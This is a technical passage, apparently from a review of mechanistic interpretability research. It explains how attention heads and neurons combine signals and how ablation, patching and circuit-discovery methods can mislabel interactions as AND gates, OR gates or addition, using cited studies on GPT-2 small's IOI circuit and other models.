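Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the heads that copied "Sally" combined a general preference for names with a more specific one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to remove these features in roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, probably because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention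 patterns of all other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

The attention score often contains several conjunctions that add together. In "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", "Mary" features in the query interacted with "token after Mary" features in the key, and aunt-or-uncle features in the query and key interacted with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak. Each pair needs both its query and key features to raise the score, but it can do so without the other pair.

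Two examples come closer to testing both the query and the key. In one, Haiku completed "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("the opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features in the query made the model predict synonyms of "petit", and suppressing "adjective" features in the key had a similar but weaker effect. In the other example, the model answered whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two agreed, and another set did so when they conflicted. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Neither example includes results for all four combinations of present and absent signals, so they show that these features matter but not that the heads compute a strict AND.

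In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compared changing one signal with changing both. They gave Llama 3.1-8B lists of objects in boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Some heads found the right box by matching both the object's identity and its place in the list. Swapping either kind of information between the keys of two boxes moved some attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Both matches therefore contribute to where the heads attend, but neither is strictly necessary.

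Kamath and colleagues' method explains a head's attention scores but doesn't capture how positions compete through softmax. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers the scores of the others, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand. The method also leaves out positional information, and it can miss important inputs in the parts of the residual stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In a multiple-choice example, these reconstruction errors prevented the researchers from tracing how the "correct answer" features arose.

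Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, used another method that addresses the competition between positions and identifies the components that wrote each signal. They split a head's combined query-key matrix into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Then, separately for the query and the keys, they removed earlier components' contributions along those directions until the attention weight after softmax fell below a threshold. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits averaged 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Because the procedure removes signals cumulatively, it finds a set whose removal is enough to bring the attention weight below the threshold, but it does not establish that every signal in the set is necessary.

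### How many pairs one head can check

A skip feature-bigram is a pair of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, that should make a head attend. The simplest matrix that checks for one pair multiplies the strength of the first feature by the strength of the second. This matrix has rank one, so it uses a single direction on each side. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy head to attend only when one particular pair was present, and it learned a matrix with a single large component. They also proved that training should produce a rank-one matrix under fairly general conditions.

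To check for several pairs, a head can add their matrices together, so that the score counts how many pairs are present. The rank of the sum can't exceed the head's dimension, so a head with 64 dimensions can check exactly for 64 unrelated pairs. There are two ways to go beyond this:

- **Tolerating errors.** The head can add many more matrices and compress the sum to rank 64. If the features point in random directions and few are active at once, the number of pairs can grow roughly with the stream's dimension times the head's dimension. In GPT-2 small, that is 768 × 64, or about 49,000. This figure ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and rough calculations for networks a few hundred units wide still show a lot of interference. No single feature can belong to more than roughly 64 pairs.
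- **Using a common rule.** If one linear map turns every query feature into its partner, the head can approximate that map without storing each pair. An induction head uses the rule "same token", which is why it also works on random text. Heads that detect the end of a line use a similar product to compare two quantities.

Softmax can make the task easier still, because the right position only needs the highest score, not an exact count. Two dimensions are enough to match any number of tokens if the head places them at different points around a circle, since the dot product is largest when the query and key are the same point. A third dimension can hold a resting token that scores slightly less than a perfect match. This scheme requires very precise numbers and works only because each position holds a single token. If several features can be present together, their vectors add up to points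 that can match the wrong token.

In Lee and colleagues' toy task, a small trained head had to match two variables at once. When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, they shared dimensions. Accuracy was 99% in most settings but about 85% for continuous variables in an eight-dimensional head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) finds that, for a fixed total number of key dimensions, many small heads can separate more relationships than a few large ones because their signals interfere less.

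### Which connections can change from token to token

The weights that connect one head's output to another head's query, key or value are fixed after training. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rewirable Circuits in Transformers with Loom Attention* that, apart from rescaling by normalisation, a transformer can only change these connections at each token by turning whole heads on or off, using an attention sink.

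Suppose a task needs head 1 to feed head X and head 3 to feed head Y, but the weights let either earlier head feed either later head. When all four heads are active, head 1 also feeds Y and head 3 also feeds X. The model can avoid this interference by giving each pair a separate part of the residual stream, but then it can't connect head 1 to Y when another token requires it. A later head computing a conjunction therefore multiplies the signal it needs with every other active signal its weights can read, and the unwanted products compete in the softmax.

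A model could avoid the problem with spare heads, but if each input of a later layer must be able to select any earlier head independently, the number of heads needed per input grows in proportion to the number of earlier heads. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is why so many heads are off. In layers 17–32 of Pythia-2.8B, only 22.9% of heads were on, compared with 74.4% in a version with loom attention, which lets each head select which earlier heads to read at every token. Both figures count attention to a sink as "off".

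Loom attention also matched ordinary transformers trained with more than three times the computation. But in a smaller model, keeping the new connections the same for every token preserved 56% of the improvement in prediction loss, so changing them from token to token accounted for less than half of it.

The analysis leaves out MLPs, which can change the connections between heads. A pair of ReLU neurons can copy one number from an earlier head's output only when a control signal is present, using the same kind of threshold as an AND neuron. Copying the whole output of a 64-dimensional head to one input of a later head would take 128 neurons. Doing this for every possible connection between two neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small would take 55,296 neurons, but each of its MLPs has 3,072. Xiao and colleagues give this construction as an upper limit and do not rule out ones that use fewer neurons.

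## Testing whether both signals are needed

A model's weights show which combinations of signals a neuron could respond to. Finding out whether it needs both signals takes an experiment with four conditions: both signals present, only A, only B, and neither. If the neuron's responses are r₁₁, r₁₀, r₀₁ and r₀₀, the non-linear excess is

E = r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀

It is 1 for an ideal AND gate, −1 for an ideal OR gate and 0 for addition. It also equals (r₁₁ − r₀₁) − (r₁₀ − r₀₀), the effect of A's signal when B's is present minus its effect when B's is absent.

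Skipping the "neither" condition can change the conclusion. Suppose a neuron has a resting response of 0.5 and each signal adds 1. The response is then 2.5 with both signals, 1.5 with either one alone and 0.5 with neither, so the excess is 2.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 0. A researcher who only compared the response to both signals with the sum of the single responses would get 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and might conclude that the signals overlap.

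### Why an AND looks redundant under ablation

Many studies report damage instead of the four responses. They start from the intact model, where both signals are present, and ablate one component or both. Removing A leaves r₀₁, removing B leaves r₁₀, and removing both leaves r₀₀. The joint damage minus the sum of the single damages is therefore

(r₁₁ − r₀₀) − (r₁₁ − r₀₁) − (r₁₁ − r₁₀)
= −(r₁₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₁ + r₀₀) = −E

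This is why the value is −1 for an ideal AND gate and +1 for two components that back each other up.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of backup in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The paper measures the difference between the two names' logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. Ablating the three main Name Mover Heads lowered this difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensated. Ablating all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

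Other papers use "redundancy" for the opposite sign. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a small transformer that decides whether a spray of particles, called a jet, came from a top quark. They ablated every pair among six important heads and interpreted negative values as redundancy, reasoning that one head partly compensates when the other is missing. But compensation makes the single ablations look harmless, which raises the value. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, the medical-model study, uses the same labels as the jet study.

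The single damages help interpret a negative value, because together with the joint damage they determine all four responses up to a constant. Rai and Ganguly give the sum of the single damages for each of their 15 pairs, and the individual values can be calculated from these sums. The last two columns of the table show the response relative to its value when both components are missing. L0H1 means head 1 in layer 0.

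| Components A and B | Damage without A | Damage without B | Damage without both | Joint minus sum | Response to A only | Response to B only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal backup pair | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaMed-8B, heads and neurons | 5.56 | 2.07 | 5.82 | −1.81 | 3.75 | 0.27 |
| Jet model, L0H1 and L1H3 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 2.57 | −0.44 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
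| Jet model, L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 | −1.51 | 0.00 | −0.78 |

In AlphaMed-8B, the neurons have almost no effect without the heads, but the heads keep about two thirds of their effect without the neurons. This may be because the neurons read what the heads write and pass some of it on. The circuit isn't an AND gate, which would need both the heads and the neurons, and it looks even less like two interchangeable parts. This result comes from a single measurement that hasn't been replicated.

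In the jet model, the effects of L0H1 and L1H3 mostly add, with a small AND-like excess. L0H1 and L0H2 have a much larger excess, but oddly, removing both heads does less damage than removing L0H1 alone. In all four pairs of heads from the same layer, the joint damage equals the smaller of the two single damages, to within rounding. This isn't true of any of the other eleven pairs. A program would produce the same pattern if its second ablation in a layer accidentally undid the first. The published numbers aren't enough to determine whether that happened, but these four pairs are weak evidence for any kind of interaction.

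### What noising and denoising should find

Patching between prompts is another way to produce the four conditions. Heimersheim and Nanda work out what results it should give for AND and OR gates. The table also includes the case where two equal signals add together.

| Experiment | AND | OR | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noising one signal in the clean run | response lost | no change | half lost |
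| Noising both | response lost | response lost | response lost |
| Denoising one signal in the corrupted run | no change | response restored | half restored |
| Denoising both | response restored | response restored | response restored |

Neither noising nor denoising alone can distinguish an AND from a case where each signal is essential for some other reason. Using both also provides a check, because noising A in the clean run and denoising B in the corrupted run both leave A corrupted and B clean. If the neuron depends only on these two signals, it must respond the same way in both experiments. If the responses differ, something else that differs between the prompts is affecting the neuron, or one head is changing the other.

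Which signals the experiment changes depends on the corrupted prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace" example, replacing both words with random ones corrupts both signals. They suggest adding prompts that replace only "Nobel" or only "Peace" to find out which component depends on which word. These prompts also provide the two conditions in which only one signal is present, without any patching.

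### A chain of heads can imitate an AND

Suppose that head A feeds head B, and only B feeds the neuron. Ablating either head stops the signal from reaching the neuron, so the neuron responds only when both heads are intact. Ablation therefore gives the same four responses as an AND gate, with an excess of +1, even though the neuron receives only one signal.

Denoising reveals only the simplest chains. If B depends only on A's signal, restoring A in the corrupted run also restores B, and the neuron responds. But if B also depends on something else that the corrupted prompt lacks, such as the matching current token that an induction head needs, restoring A doesn't restore B. The neuron then doesn't respond, so the chain still looks like an AND.

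Path patching distinguishes a chain, where A affects the neuron only through B, from a conjunction of A and B by changing only what A sends directly to the neuron. In a chain, this has no effect. In a conjunction, the neuron stops firing even though B's output stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a mixed arrangement in which A affects a later component directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens that effect. Path patching can distinguish this from a pure chain, but ordinary patching can't. Two heads in the same layer can't form a chain, since both read the residual stream before either has written to it.

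### Two heads that only add

A task can require two heads even if no component combines their signals in a conjunction. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models without MLPs or normalisation on a symbolic version of IOI. Each input contained two names, then a repeat of one of them, and the model had to predict the name that appeared once. The vocabulary had six names, giving 60 possible sequences.

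A one-layer model with two heads solved the task perfectly. A model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. The two heads' outputs combined by simple addition rather than an AND, even though both heads were needed. One head wrote approximately the sum of the two names' directions, and the other wrote approximately the correct name's direction minus the wrong one's. Adding these outputs doubles the correct name's direction and cancels the wrong one's.

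The table shows an idealised version in which each head changes the logits by 3. The probabilities are for the correct name among all six.

| Heads active | Correct name's logit | Wrong name's logit | Logit difference | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Sum head only | 3 | 3 | 0 | 45% |
| Difference head only | 3 | −3 | 6 | 83% |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 | 99% |
| Excess | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.13 |

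The excess is zero for every logit, as it must be in this architecture, because the logits are a linear function of the heads' outputs. Any conditional computation must happen inside a head, where the attention scores depend on which name is repeated. The idealised difference head produces the right name on its own, so the failure of the one-head model doesn't mean that each head in the two-head model is necessary. The one-head model was trained separately and had to learn its own solution. Unlike the idealised head in the table, Adhikari's actual difference head also wrote a little along the sum direction.

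A two-layer version with one head per layer behaved more like a chain. Removing the first head's output from the second head's query reduced accuracy by about 100%, and removing it from the value by about 93%. The query and value both carry information from the same earlier head, so this strong dependence is not evidence of a conjunction of two earlier heads.

### How the choice of metric creates gates

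The last column of the table above shows that an additive circuit can have a non-zero excess when the measurement is a probability. The excess can be much larger than in that table, and it can be positive or negative. In the next table, each of two signals adds exactly 3 to the logit difference between a right and a wrong answer. The two prompts differ only in the value of that difference before either signal is added.

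| Signals present | Hard prompt: logit difference | Probability | Right answer? | Easy prompt: logit difference | Probability | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 2% | no | −1 | 27% | no |
| One | −1 | 27% | no | 2 | 88% | yes |
| Both | 2 | 88% | yes | 5 | 99% | yes |
| Excess | 0 | +0.36 | +1 | 0 | −0.50 | −1 |

Accuracy makes the two signals look like a perfect AND on the hard prompt and a perfect OR on the easy one. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability or accuracy. The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted model often strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that only damages the model can then lower that answer's logit and look like a partial recovery.

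*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) contains an example of the threshold problem. It examined heads in vision-language models that favour stored knowledge over what an image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 such heads together changed the answer on some images, and in 85.5% of those cases no single ablation changed it. The single ablations still reduced the logit margin by between 0.2 and 1.7, as would be expected if the heads' contributions added up and the answer changed only when the total crossed a threshold. Measuring only whether the answer changed would make the heads look like backups for one another.

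KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has moved, causes a different problem because, for small changes, it grows with the square of the shift in the logits. If two heads shift the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, removing both produces four times the KL divergence of removing one, or twice the sum from removing each alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in a language model, ablated ten heads together and, for two of three types of sycophancy, found KL divergences 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum from ablating each head alone. It interprets this as dependence between heads, but heads that contribute independently and push the logits in partly similar directions could produce the same ratios.

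Measuring the neuron's own response avoids these problems, because the output metric no longer enters into it.

### Normalisation and unnatural activations

Normalisation can make two signals that add look redundant, as the earlier examples showed, and it can also make them look like an AND. Suppose head B contributes 1 to the neuron's weighted sum. Head A contributes nothing to the sum but cancels a large part of the rest of the stream, so removing A doubles the divisor. The pre-activation is then 0 without B, 0.5 with B alone and 1 with both, an excess of +0.5. B's effect depends on A even though the neuron receives no signal from A.

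Researchers can control for rescaling by holding the normalisation divisor at its value from the run with both signals and repeating the measurement. Any interaction that disappears came from rescaling. Gong and colleagues applied this control to the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The signal that identified the backups became stronger when they froze normalisation, so rescaling did not produce it.

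Ablation can create an AND in another way, by giving the neuron inputs that it never receives in normal use. Suppose two heads each contribute 0.6 to a ReLU neuron at every token, and a further 0.6 when they carry their signals. The neuron's bias is −1.2. On natural text, the constant contributions cancel the bias and the neuron simply adds its two signals. Setting a head's output to zero removes the constant part as well:

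| Condition | Natural inputs | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 0.6 | 0 |
| B only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Excess | 0 | +1.2 |

The ablation has made an additive neuron look like a strict AND. Replacing each head's output with its average would nearly fix this if the signals are rare, because the average would be close to the constant part. If the signals are common, the average includes much of the signal, so the signal is still partly present in the "absent" condition.

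Corrupted inputs can also be too unusual. Rai and Ganguly added random noise to the particles' momenta, at scales from 0.05 to 2 times their natural spread. At every scale, the noise led the model to classify the jets, with high confidence, as not coming from top quarks. Swapping in particles from other jets in the data had no such effect. They suspect that noise is a poor choice for any model trained on a narrow range of inputs, and recommend corruptions that stay within that range.

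### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation measure different things, even on natural prompts. Patching replaces a component's contribution on one prompt with its contribution on another, so the effect depends on the difference between the two. Ablation removes the whole contribution on one prompt. If a component contributes 5 on one prompt and 4 on the other, patching it has an effect of 1, but ablating it on the second prompt has an effect of 4.

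*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can disagree for every component, by constructing pairs of prompts on which patching any one component reverses the model's decision but ablating it does not. In a small example, two components each contribute +1 to the decision score on prompt 1 and −1 on prompt 2. The rest of the model contributes −0.5 on prompt 1 and +0.5 on prompt 2, so the scores are 1.5 and −1.5. The sign of the score determines the decision.

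On prompt 1, the two methods give these scores:

| Components changed | Patched from prompt 2 | Ablated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | −2.5 | −0.5 |

If the researcher records only the decision, patching makes the components look like an AND, since changing either one reverses the decision. Ablation makes them look like an OR, since the decision changes only when both are removed. The model contains neither a gate nor a backup mechanism, and the scores themselves have an excess of zero under both methods.

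Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, measured the disagreement between patching and ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. For each of five pairs of names in the IOI task, a search selected six attention heads or MLP blocks to restore as much of the correct answer as possible when their outputs were patched together. Khemais then set the outputs of the same six components to zero. The effects of the two methods differed by between 0.224 and 0.852, on a scale where 1 is full recovery of the answer. The smallest gap came from the pair for which the search had recovered only 67% of the answer. These results show that the methods disagree in a real model, but they don't test the theory closely, because they concern groups of components and the theory doesn't predict how large the gap should be.

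Khemais also compared the effect of ablating one head and one MLP block together to the effects of ablating each alone, in the three circuits that contained both. The interaction ranged from 6.6% to 32.7% of the summed single effects. In two of the three circuits, the MLP block came before the head, so it could not have combined the head's signal with another. In the third, the head came first and the interaction had an AND-like sign, but it was also the smallest of the three.

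An interaction at the model's output can therefore arise in many places between the two components and the answer, and these contributions can cancel. In five small transformers trained on a synthetic task, Khemais split the interaction from ablating components in several layers into a part that arose within layers and a part that arose between them. The median sizes were 0.31 and 0.59 logits, respectively, but the median total was only 0.30. So a result near zero at the output doesn't rule out a conjunction in an individual neuron.

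### A protocol for one neuron and two heads

A convincing test has to measure the neuron directly, use realistic inputs, and show that the neuron's response affects the model's output. The steps below do this for a neuron N and two earlier heads, A and B.

1. **Find natural prompts for all four conditions.** For a neuron that might detect "Michael Jordan", suitable prompts would contain "Michael Jordan", "Michael Smith", "Keith Jordan" and "Keith Smith". Many such sets are necessary, because one name can have associations of its own. Check that each head's contribution to N changes with the signal it is supposed to carry. A test of two heads also needs prompts in which both signals come from other positions, unlike the surname here.

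2. **Patch only the paths from the heads to N.** Starting from the prompt with both signals, replace what A sends to N with what it sends on a prompt without A's signal. Do the same for B, and then for both. Repeat the experiment in reverse, starting from the prompt with neither signal. Other components must keep their original values, including any that read from A or B. This removes chains, and a difference between the two directions reveals how much the rest of the stream affects the result.

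3. **Record the response before and after the activation function.** With the paths isolated and the divisor fixed, the pre-activation is a sum, so its excess has to be zero and any other value points to an error in the experiment. An excess after the activation function then comes from N itself. On the unpatched prompts, the pre-activation can have an excess of its own if earlier components have already combined the signals. Google DeepMind found this in many of the neurons they tested on athletes' names. For a gated neuron, both of its readings need the same treatment.

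4. **Compare all four responses.** Check that the response to each single signal is no higher than the response to neither, since a positive excess alone doesn't establish a strict AND. Let the divisor vary again to see whether the result survives under the model's normal operation.

5. **Check the effect on the output.** On the prompt with both signals, replace N's activation with r₁₀ + r₀₁ − r₀₀, which is the value it would have if the signals simply added. The change in the logit difference is the contribution of the conjunction alone. Measure it once with later components free to respond and once with them frozen, since they may compensate for the change.

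6. **Repeat the test with other heads.** The comparison heads should be in similar layers and have effects of similar size. Gong and colleagues used such a control for their backup heads: they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the Name Mover Heads in depth and damage. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups. If many unrelated pairs of heads pass the test for N, the neuron has a threshold but no special need for A and B.

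## What patching, pruning and pairwise ablation find

The protocol for one neuron starts with two heads that a researcher already suspects. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, so finding candidates requires a search. The searches described here treat each head and each MLP layer as a single unit. They find many heads that depend on each other, but not the neurons that combine those heads' signals.

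### Three ways to search for a circuit

Automated circuit discovery treats a model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge stands for what one node contributes to the input of a later one. The aim is to find a small set of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when all the other edges carry values from a corrupted prompt. Chen and colleagues compare three kinds of method:

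- **Greedy removal.** ACDC starts with the complete graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it swaps the clean value for the corrupted one and measures how much further the output moves from the original, using KL divergence. If the increase is below a threshold, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise, ACDC restores it.
- **Gradient estimates.** Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the difference between an edge's corrupted and clean values by the gradient of the output metric. This estimates the effect of every edge at once, on the assumption that all the other edges keep their original values.
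- **Learned masks.** EdgePruning gives each edge an adjustable mask that sets whether it carries its clean or its corrupted value. It trains all the masks together to keep the output close to the original while using few edges.

All three methods normally use noising but can also use denoising. Chen and colleagues tried both on a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. The heads feed an activation function that acts as either an AND gate, ReLU(x − 1), or an OR gate, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The table shows how many of the two edges each method found.

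| Method | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| EAP | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EdgePruning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

When the two heads' outputs simply added, every method found both edges in both directions.

Under noising, corrupting either input of the AND gate removes the response, so ACDC keeps both edges. Under denoising, restoring the first input changes nothing, so ACDC treats that edge as unimportant and leaves it clean. Restoring the second input then completes the pair and changes the output, so ACDC keeps only the second edge. Which edge it keeps therefore depends on the search order. EdgePruning also keeps one of the two, depending on the masks' starting values.

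EAP behaves differently because it uses the gradient at the starting state. When both signals are present, the AND gate is on the sloping part of the ReLU, so both edges get a score. When neither is present, the gate is on the flat part, where the gradient is zero, so both edges score zero.

Even under noising, the gradient can overstate the effect of each signal in an AND. In the earlier example of a ReLU neuron with a bias of −1.0 and two signals of 0.7, removing one signal lowers the response from 0.4 to 0. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.7, because it is a linear estimate that keeps falling below the threshold, where the actual response stays at 0. The predicted falls for the two signals add up to 1.4, which is 3.5 times the original response.

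### Sorting edges into gates

Chen and colleagues use the difference between noising and denoising to sort edges into the AND, OR and ADDER gates defined earlier. Their analysis assumes that the receiver feeds the output directly, because further gates in between could hide its effect. They derive two results:

1. Noising recovers all the edges of AND and ADDER gates, but not of OR gates. Denoising recovers all the edges of OR and ADDER gates, but not of AND gates.
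2. The smallest circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour contains every AND and ADDER edge, and one edge from each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal does the most damage contains every OR and ADDER edge, and one edge from each AND gate.

Removing one input is enough to disable an AND gate, so a search for the smallest set of edges whose removal damages the circuit may find only one of the two heads.

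The first result lets researchers classify edges by running the search once with noising and once with denoising. They label edges found only under noising as AND, those found only under denoising as OR, and those found under both as ADDER.

This rule does not quite fit the toy results. ACDC and EdgePruning find one edge of an AND gate under denoising, so that edge appears in both circuits and the rule labels it ADDER. In a two-input AND gate, only the other edge would get the right label. EAP avoids this problem because it finds neither edge under denoising.

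Chen and colleagues tested the AND, OR and ADDER labels in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For each receiver, they removed one or two randomly chosen edges with the same label, measured the change in KL divergence, and repeated this 30 times. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing a single OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one.

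The AND result is the most informative of the three, because the rule already selects OR edges for having little effect on their own. The AND result is hard to explain by addition, since removing two similar contributions should raise the KL divergence far more than removing one. A chain of heads cannot explain it either, since cutting an edge changes only what one component sends to the receiver. But the test measures the model's output, so the interaction may arise in a later component that reads from the receiver.

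Combining the two directions also made the search more repeatable. With noising alone, ACDC and EdgePruning keep an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, so the circuit changes from run to run. Chen and colleagues compared 30 IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, each from a different random seed. With both directions, two circuits differed on average by about 90 fewer edges for EdgePruning, 22 fewer for ACDC and 5 fewer for EAP. The combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from noising alone, so Chen and colleagues regard their contribution as largely theoretical.

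### Why the number of AND gates is uncertain

Real neurons respond in degrees, so whether one is labelled an AND gate or an ADDER depends on the threshold for keeping an edge. For example, the ReLU neuron with a bias of −0.5 responds with 0.2 to either signal alone and 0.9 to both. Removing one of the two signals lowers the response by 0.7, but restoring one when both are missing raises it by only 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, only noising detects the edges, so the neuron counts as an AND gate. If the threshold is lowered to 0.1, denoising detects them too, and the neuron counts as an ADDER.

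The sizes of the two circuits also affect the labels. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. When the denoising circuit was much smaller, it missed many ADDER edges, which were then labeled AND. When it was much larger, the extra ADDER edges were labeled OR. They therefore kept the two circuits about equal in size. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the rule always produces as many AND edges as OR edges, whatever the model computes.

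The proportions also vary with the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while EAP found far fewer OR edges. EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges, because it scores each edge separately, which splits the effect of an AND gate between its inputs. These counts cannot establish how common AND gates are in GPT-2 small.

Different methods can find different circuits for the same task. Li and Subramani compared two attribution methods and found that the resulting circuits shared only 23% of their combined components. With one of those methods, the circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

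### Which heads the gates connect

The IOI circuit shows what kinds of heads these gates connect. It includes the name movers, backup name movers and previous-token heads described earlier. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the other four types have the following roles:

- **Duplicate-token heads** attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat.
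- **Induction heads** detect the repeat by a second route, using information from the previous-token heads.
- **S-inhibition heads** bring the signal to the last position, where it steers the name movers away from "John". The S stands for "subject".
- **Negative name movers** work against the right name.

Chen and colleagues looked up these roles for the gates that ACDC found. AND gates mostly joined heads with different roles. For example, induction heads received AND edges from duplicate-token and previous-token heads, and name movers received them from S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. This makes sense because two heads that do the same job can replace each other. However, the pattern comes from inspecting the graph of one model on one task.

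ADDER gates tended to combine components from early and late layers, often including MLPs. Across IOI and two other tasks, replacing an ADDER gate changed the output more than replacing an AND or OR gate. But this result probably overstates how much of the circuit is additive, because the ADDER label covers more than addition. By definition it includes receivers with a single important sender, and in practice it also includes weak ANDs and the AND edges that the rule mislabels.

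An AND gate into an MLP layer is also not the same as an AND in a neuron, because the search treats the whole layer as one node. Suppose one neuron in a layer computes an AND, two others compute an OR by subtraction, and both results add to the stream in the same direction:

| Signals present | AND neuron | OR neurons | Whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 |

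The layer as a whole computes exact addition, so the search would label it an ADDER even though it contains an AND neuron. A layer can also look like an AND gate when none of its neurons is one. This happens if each neuron responds to one signal and a later component applies a threshold to the sum of their outputs.

This limitation can affect most of a circuit. In two Gemma 2 models, Li and Subramani found that MLP layers made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the circuits that a variant of EAP identified.

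### Every combination of ten heads

In June 2026, Aghilar and colleagues ablated ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small in all 1,024 possible combinations, replacing each ablated head's output with its average. The ten were three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, one induction head, one duplicate-token head and one previous-token head. They tested each combination on 30 prompts and ran the whole experiment with five different sets of prompts.

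Ten heads form 45 pairs. For each pair, the other eight heads can be present or absent in 256 combinations, called contexts. In each context, Aghilar and colleagues calculated what amounts to the non-linear excess of the logit difference between the two names. They define a pair's synergy as its largest positive excess in any context, and its redundancy as the size of its largest negative excess. The table gives averages in logits for seven of the twelve combinations of roles.

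| Roles | Pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Duplicate-token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 1 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

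Aghilar and colleagues interpret the strongest synergy, between induction and S-inhibition heads, as cooperation to suppress competing tokens. But induction heads feed S-inhibition heads, and a chain like this produces a positive excess under ablation just as an AND does. The induction and previous-token pair is also a chain, as are the duplicate-token and S-inhibition pairs. The most redundant pair is two heads that detect the repeated name by parallel routes. The results fit the known wiring of the circuit well, but they do not show that any component needs two separate signals, which path patching could test.

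The results agree only partly with Chen and colleagues' AND gates. A gate joining S-inhibition and induction heads at a name mover would fit the synergy of 0.383. A gate joining duplicate-token and previous-token heads at an induction head should also produce synergy, but that pair has almost none. The duplicate-token head may affect the output mainly by another route, such as its direct connection to the S-inhibition heads. That would hide an interaction at the induction head.

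The size of the strongest synergy is uncertain. The figure of 0.383 is an average over four pairs that all include the same induction head, 5.5 (head 5 in layer 5). Elsewhere, the paper gives the strongest single pair a synergy minus redundancy of only 0.193, which cannot be right if its group averages 0.380. The finding that synergy exceeds redundancy looks more secure, because in a larger analysis of 26 heads, synergy averaged 0.475 and redundancy 0.045 across 16 pairs of induction and S-inhibition heads.

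The paper also describes same-role pairs of heads as mostly redundant, but in the ten-head experiment both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads had more synergy than redundancy. In the larger analysis, synergy and redundancy were nearly equal for both groups.

Aghilar and colleagues highlight three heads that ordinary patching would almost miss: the name movers 10.0 and 9.9, and the previous-token head 4.11. Restoring each one while the other nine stayed ablated changed the logit difference by −0.235, −0.052 and −0.020. In the most favourable context, the same heads raised it by 0.783, 0.534 and 0.441. This is the expected result of denoising heads that depend on others. A name mover, for example, selects the right name less reliably without the signal from the S-inhibition heads. Head 10.0 fits the description less well than 9.9 and 4.11, because its single effect was about as large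 as that of the S-inhibition head 7.3 (0.222), but negative.

### Interactions among three heads

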